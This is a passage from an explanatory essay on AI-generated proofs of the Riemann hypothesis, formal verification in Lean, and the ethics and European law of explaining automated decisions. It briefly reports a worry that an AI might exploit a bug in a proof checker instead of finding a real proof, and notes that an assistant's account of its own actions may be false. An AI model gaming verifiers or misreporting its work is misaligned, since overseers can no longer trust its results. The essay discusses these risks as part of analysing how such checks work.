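The first question still needs human judgement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A worse mistake would be a statement that is true and provable but isn't the one people care about. Buzzard says that about 38 of the 290 Lean files OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October 2026 don't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never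 said they did.

The same problem arose with the assistant's instruction to get you there on time. A check can work perfectly even if someone has written down the wrong thing to check. That risk is unusually low for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had agreed on the formal statement before anyone had a proof.

People also have to trust the programs that do the checking. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Two of the checkers in this case, including one that Breitner wrote, come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Nobody had to understand Alpöge's argument or trust Claude to rely on these checks.

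### What mathematicians still wanted

The result surprised few mathematicians, since most had long believed the hypothesis. They hoped a proof would provide new ideas. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. It adds that the proof is so long, broad and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains ideas that will work elsewhere.

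Alpöge agreed that the code was in poor shape. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him saying it "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that a team soon compressed it to some 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. The shorter code makes the proof easier to check and study, but a reader would still have to work out which steps contain the new ideas.

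*Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, an article in the Brazilian magazine *Superinteressante*, describes the knowledge that is missing when mathematicians have a proof they can't yet read. Someone who spends months on a proof learns which approaches fail and why, and which steps are essential and which are just technical. Some of this gets into the written version. Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. The article also mentions an earlier 49-page AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, which he could do only because he had understood it.

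Others have begun to explain Alpöge's proof. RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the proof into three stages. The first and hardest proves an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this limit. The third rules out zeros to the left, because a symmetry of the function would give each one a partner to the right. You can follow this outline without being able to check the first stage, and a mathematician can use it to see where to look for the new ideas.

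The number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks of all 175,187 files of the proof's code found no errors. He also wrote a 265-page draft, with help from AI, that aims to present the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove, so it is incomplete as a proof, while the code is complete. But the draft is more useful to someone who wants to know how the argument works.

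### Certificates and explanations

A certificate, in the sense that matters here, is something that lets people confirm a result is right without understanding how anyone found it or why it holds. A small example is the claim that 8,051 is not a prime number:

```
certificate:   83 × 97 = 8,051
explanation:   8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7)
```

You can check the first line with a calculator, and it settles the question. The second line also shows where the factors come from, and you can use the same idea on other numbers. For example, 9,975 is 100² − 5², so it equals 95 × 105. Someone who had seen only the first line would have to factor 9,975 from scratch.

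In this example, the explanation also proves the result, but an explanation does not always do so. When Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, was working on a 940-page manuscript about the same problem. Masullo himself says it has a number of problems and is far from ready (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Although the manuscript is written for people to read, nobody can rely on its conclusion yet.

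A certificate and an explanation can even concern different arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper doesn't match the Lean proof. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So someone who studied the paper to learn why the certified proof works could be studying a different argument.

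Whether mathematicians need an explanation depends on what they want to do. Many papers prove that something follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and readers now need only the certificate to accept those conclusions. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to understand the proof.

### Certificates in everyday work

In some everyday tasks, as in mathematics, a certificate can replace an explanation. If you have to arrive before nine and spend less than 300 euros, a simple program can check the assistant's booking against the timetable and the fare, and it doesn't matter how the assistant found it. A program can also check that nobody in a schedule works two shifts at once, or that a list is in alphabetical order. In such cases the reliability argument is right, and a good check is better than a good explanation because it works even if the assistant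 is careless or dishonest.

The check for the flight is still weaker than the one for the Riemann hypothesis. The program relies on the nine o'clock deadline you gave it and the airline's landing time, so it wouldn't detect that your calendar was out of date. It also can't confirm that an early conversation with the client is worth the lost sleep, because there is no rule for that until you decide. Kambhampati lists proofs of correctness among the explanations that one system might give another, and separates them from the rationales that people need. Software can use such a proof without evaluating the goal, but the person who set the goal may want to change it.

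Most joint work also continues after the result. Mathematicians could take a day to run their checks because the hypothesis wouldn't change and nobody had to coordinate with Claude in the meantime. But you have to plan your morning around the assistant's booking and react when something changes. If the client cancels the nine o'clock conversation, a certificate that the flight lands before nine is still valid, but you can't tell from it that you no longer need the early flight.

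## When people are owed an explanation

An employee who has to catch the seven o'clock flight may think that somebody owes her an explanation of why she was assigned it, even if there is a certificate that the company's travel schedule is the cheapest possible.

### Holding people to account

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher Peter Strawson studied what people expect of one another by looking at what they resent. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person. Strawson contrasted such reactions with an "objective attitude", in which you see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. You may fear or pity a person suffering from delusions, but you don't demand that he justify himself.

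Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), asks what gives people the standing to make such demands. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could tell him it hurts and hope he cares, and a bystander could give him the same reason to move. You could also demand that he move because it is your foot. Darwall thinks this demand makes sense only if the man can recognise your authority to make it and hold himself to it.

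Thomas Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that people should be able to justify their conduct to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The employee could reasonably reject a rule that the newest person always takes the early flight, but she would find it harder to reject one that gives everybody a turn.

A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the philosopher Angela Smith's idea that a person is answerable for her conduct if others can sensibly ask for the reasons she takes to justify it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent acting on someone's behalf has declined a series of students' requests for supervision. That person owes an answer, but she becomes open to blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

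Not every decision requires a full explanation, and when little is at stake, one may be unnecessary. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light. A simple description of what happened is enough to support the ticket.

### Whether an AI system can answer

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss them with the agent and impose a sanction. Kun thinks too much of today's AI fails on all three counts. Unlike a credit score, an assistant built on a language model can discuss its actions, but its account of them may be false, and a penalty would fall on the company that runs it.

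In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that asking an automated system for its reasons is a mistake, like asking a cloud why it rained on you. The comparison fits a credit-scoring system better than an assistant that can read an employee's complaint and rebook her flight. But the assistant could do both without recognising her authority to complain, and Darwall requires that recognition. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever recognise such authority, and an apology from one wouldn't settle the question.

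*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an autonomous agent may have no human operator. It recommends developing ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or something associated with it, such as its owner if one can be found. Shutting down such an agent or seizing money it controls could prevent further harm or compensate a victim, which is a good reason to have these powers when no owner can be traced. But when there is an owner, penalising the software could let the owner escape accountability, and the employee would still not know why she got the early flight.

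For now, people have to answer for what AI systems do, and often several people are answerable for different things. *No One to Blame* (2026) reports a proposal by the researcher Maranke Wieringa that developers and users should each account for their part in a system's design, use and results. In the flight example, the developer could explain how the assistant weighs money against sleep, while the company would have to explain why it told the assistant to minimise cost.

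### A nurse, a patient and a recommendation

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend insulin doses. The system recommends eight units for a patient before lunch, and a nurse injects them. But the patient is fasting for a scan. His blood sugar drops, and he faints and breaks his wrist. Later he asks the nurse why she gave him so much insulin.

"The system recommended it" may be a true reason explanation, but the patient wants to know why that was a good enough reason to inject him. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) discusses a similar case, in which someone who ranks candidates by a software rating truthfully explains that relying on it is the best she can do with her limited time and training. The paper argues that officials are only nominally answerable if the public can demand an answer from an official who uses such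 software but not from its developer.

The nurse could likewise say that the hospital told her to use the system and that it usually chooses doses better than she does. This might excuse her, but the patient still wouldn't know why the dose was wrong for him.

How much the nurse has to answer for depends on what she could see. If the screen showed "8 units, assuming lunch at 12:30" and she knew about the scan, she has to explain why she didn't stop. If it showed only "8 units", she might reasonably have assumed that the system had taken the fast into account, since it was in his record. The hospital then has to explain why it asked nurses to act on recommendations they couldn't check, and the developer has to explain why the software didn't account for the fast.

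| Who answers | For what | What they need from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Giving this dose to this patient | The facts the dose depends on, before she injects it |
| Hospital | Choosing the system and telling nurses how far to rely on it | Records of its recommendations, nurses' changes to them and any harm |
| Developer | How the software turns a patient's record into a dose | A log that lets engineers run the case again with the fast added or removed |

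The information has to be faithful. If the system's later explanation is that it chose eight units because the patient's blood sugar was high that morning, but the dose was based on something else, the nurse may repeat the explanation in good faith and the patient will get a false answer from someone he trusts.

The system doesn't have to apologise or promise to do better. The nurse can apologise, and the hospital can promise that the software will include a question about whether a patient is eating. But the nurse, the hospital and the developer could also each blame one of the others. The nurse relied on the hospital, the hospital relied on the developer's tests, and the developer expected the hospital to enter fasts in a particular field. To avoid this, they would have to agree who is responsible for what before the system is used.

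### The argument for a right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for evaluating teachers, called IMPACT, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The patient had somebody to ask, but the fired teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this example in *The Right to Explanation*, where she argues that people in such situations have a moral right to an explanation.

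Vredenburgh follows Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit has to protect an important and widely shared interest against a threat, do so better than the alternatives, and come at a tolerable cost. Her argument is roughly:

1. People have an important interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
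4. The cost of giving explanations is tolerable.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

Vredenburgh defines informed self-advocacy as the ability to stand up for one's interests and pursue them within a set of rules. A teacher needs it to comment on how the city plans to evaluate teachers, find out what she should improve, and appeal if her evaluation contains a mistake. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is strong enough to justify a right only in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control access to things like credit. Workplaces can be such institutions because people can't easily do without a job, whereas they can leave a book club whose rules make no sense to them.

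The second premise also applies beyond AI. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. never learns what crime the court accuses him of. Power and complexity make institutions opaque, and algorithms can make them more so, for example when a platform automatically removes workers whose ratings fall too low.

An obvious objection to the third premise is that evidence of wrongdoing may be enough. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint even though nobody had explained the rejections. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer and that most people in his position wouldn't have known what to do with the evidence. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score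 may not know that the employer used it to judge whether she was trustworthy, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores can show this. She can't dispute the employer's reason for using the score until she knows what that reason is.

One objection to the fourth premise is that simple explanations may leave out what matters, while detailed ones may be useful only to experts. A company could tailor an explanation to each person, but this would be expensive. Vredenburgh's solution is to require only a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, and to give people free access to experts who can help them use it.

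Her best example is an Australian system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits:

```
what she earned:         13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0 = 26,000
what the system assumed: 26,000 / 26 = 1,000 in every fortnight
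```

The system calculates that she was earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming to have no income, and sends her a debt notice. Once she knows the general rule, she can see the mistake without a detailed account of her own case.

General rules are less helpful when the mistake concerns only one person. If a bank has mixed up an applicant's file with a namesake's, studying its lending rules won't reveal the error. Vredenburgh's experts might help. She quotes an Indiana state senator who described how, after the state automated its welfare decisions, people received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature they had forgotten. But an expert would need access to the person's own file to help in this way, so the right has to include more than general rules.

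Some systems may be too complex to describe both simply and accurately. If such a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh thinks the right to an explanation can forbid its use. Respecting the right can therefore mean giving up a more accurate system, a burden that is harder to call tolerable than writing a letter. For benefits such as a job offer, she allows more abstract explanations, as long as all the applicants are in an equally good position to understand the rules.

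### Doubts about the right

Taylor has three objections to a right to explanation. First, it may be impossible to find out which factors affected a complex system's decision. Second, even if it is possible, people may need reasons that the system doesn't have. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Loan history might indicate how responsibly someone borrows, or it might only correlate with being rich. To judge whether the refusal was fair, the applicant needs to know why the bank counts it. Third, Taylor thinks a right to such information would subject companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced.

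The objection about reasons is strong against asking the software for an explanation but weaker against asking the bank. Perhaps nobody at the bank chose loan history as a factor, because the software found the pattern in old data. The bank still decided to act on the pattern and can say why it considers that acceptable. Taylor replies that companies often keep their reasons secret, but a right to explanation would be one way to end that. On the objection about burden, Vredenburgh points out that some laws already require something similar. American lenders must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit, and British employers must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks.

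Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, which resembles the argument that reliable systems need not explain themselves. This can work well for groups. In 2020, an automated system calculated grades for many British school students who couldn't sit their exams, and gave lower grades to students from schools with weak results. People could see from the pattern alone that this was unfair. But a student couldn't tell from the pattern whether her own grade was a mistake. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individuals' control over their lives.

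Other philosophers, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), argue in *All you need is…. justification* that explanations are the wrong thing to demand, and that people who want to challenge decisions need AI that is justifiable rather than transparent. If the fruit picker owes the money, a sound calculation of the debt settles the matter, however the software reached its figure. A justification is less useful to someone who suspects discrimination, because a bank could defend a refusal with good reasons that didn't influence the decision.

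*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate this duty. If so, the city may have wronged its teachers in how it made its decisions, before any of them asked for an explanation.

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) goes further and argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. If that is correct, failing to give someone an explanation usually doesn't violate her rights. Explanations can still be valuable, and institutions may have good reasons to give them.

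### Contesting a decision and adapting to it

A person who has received an unwelcome decision can try to have it changed or to get a better one next time. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2018 that counterfactual explanations could help with both. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way, such as "If your income had been 40,000 euros, you would have got the loan."

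To find one, a program starts with the applicant's data, x, and looks for altered data, x′, that minimise this quantity:

```
λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

f(x′)     the system's result for the altered data
y′        the result the applicant wanted
d(x, x′)  how far the altered data are from her real data
λ         how much it matters to reach the wanted result
```

With a large λ, the program searches for the smallest change that would have given the applicant the result she wanted. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its software works, and she doesn't have to understand it.

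Suppose a bank's software scores applicants by taking their income in thousands of euros, subtracting twice their debts, and adding 10 points if they live in certain postcodes. It grants loans to people who score at least 20. An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 10,000 lives outside those postcodes, so she scores 30 − 20 = 10. Each of these changes would have got her the loan:

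| Change | New score | What she can do with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 40,000 euros | 40 − 20 = 20 | Adapt, if she can earn more |
| Debts of 5,000 euros | 30 − 10 = 20 | Adapt, by paying off half of what she owes |
| A different postcode | 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 | Contest the decision, if the bank has no good reason to use postcodes |

All three statements are true. The one about debts is probably the most helpful for her next application, and a program that measured changes in euros would rank it above the one about income. But if the bank tells her only about the debts, she won't find out that her address counted against her. People need to hear about something they can change in order to adapt, but to contest a decision they often need to hear about something they can't change or shouldn't have to.

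Even the statement about postcodes shows only that they affected the decision. To argue that they shouldn't, the applicant needs to know why the bank uses them, which is the kind of reason Vredenburgh thinks people are owed. To help people adapt, Vredenburgh prefers information about what actually makes them likely to repay loans. Otherwise, the applicant could borrow 5,000 euros from a friend, meet the software's criteria, and be no better able to afford the loan.

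*Beyond transparency* adds the political objection that counterfactual explanations promise to empower people but make them dependent on others. In this example, the applicant depends on whoever decides which of the three changes she hears about, and on someone with the power to change the decision. As Vredenburgh notes, an explanation can't overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that process is of little use to people who can't tell whether to appeal.

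### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights are narrower than the one Sreedharan and colleagues attribute to the GDPR, which is a right to contestable explanations for all machine decisions that affect people.

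The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information she later received suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which excludes a plausible account of some other procedure.

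The court said the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their views and contest decisions. It said a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, may be enough. Giving them the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not sufficient. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

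Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system from the act's Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as employment, education and credit. Article 86 excludes the annex's critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation, not the system's developer, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

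Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. The right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed the classification rules, which now apply to Annex III systems from that December date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

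### People who work with AI systems

These laws protect the people a decision is about, and people who work with an AI system are mostly not among them. You have no right under either law to know why your assistant booked the seven o'clock flight, because an early start is not a significant legal effect. The nurse has no right to know why the system recommended eight units, because the recommendation concerns the patient. She would be protected if the decision were about her, for example if the hospital dismissed her based on an AI system's evaluation of her work.

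Even the patient may fall outside these rules. The AI Act treats medical devices separately from the uses in Annex III, so Article 86 would normally not cover the dosing software. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply either, because a nurse decided to give the injection. However, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a nurse who nearly always follows the software, but this is uncertain.

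Other parts of the AI Act should help co-workers indirectly. Articles 13 and 14 require developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and people can oversee the systems properly. But neither article gives the nurse a personal right to an explanation.

She has a stronger moral claim to an explanation than a legal one. The hospital expects her to act on the system's recommendations and to face the patient when something goes wrong. If she has to answer to the patient for the injection, the hospital owes her the information she needs to decide whether to give it.
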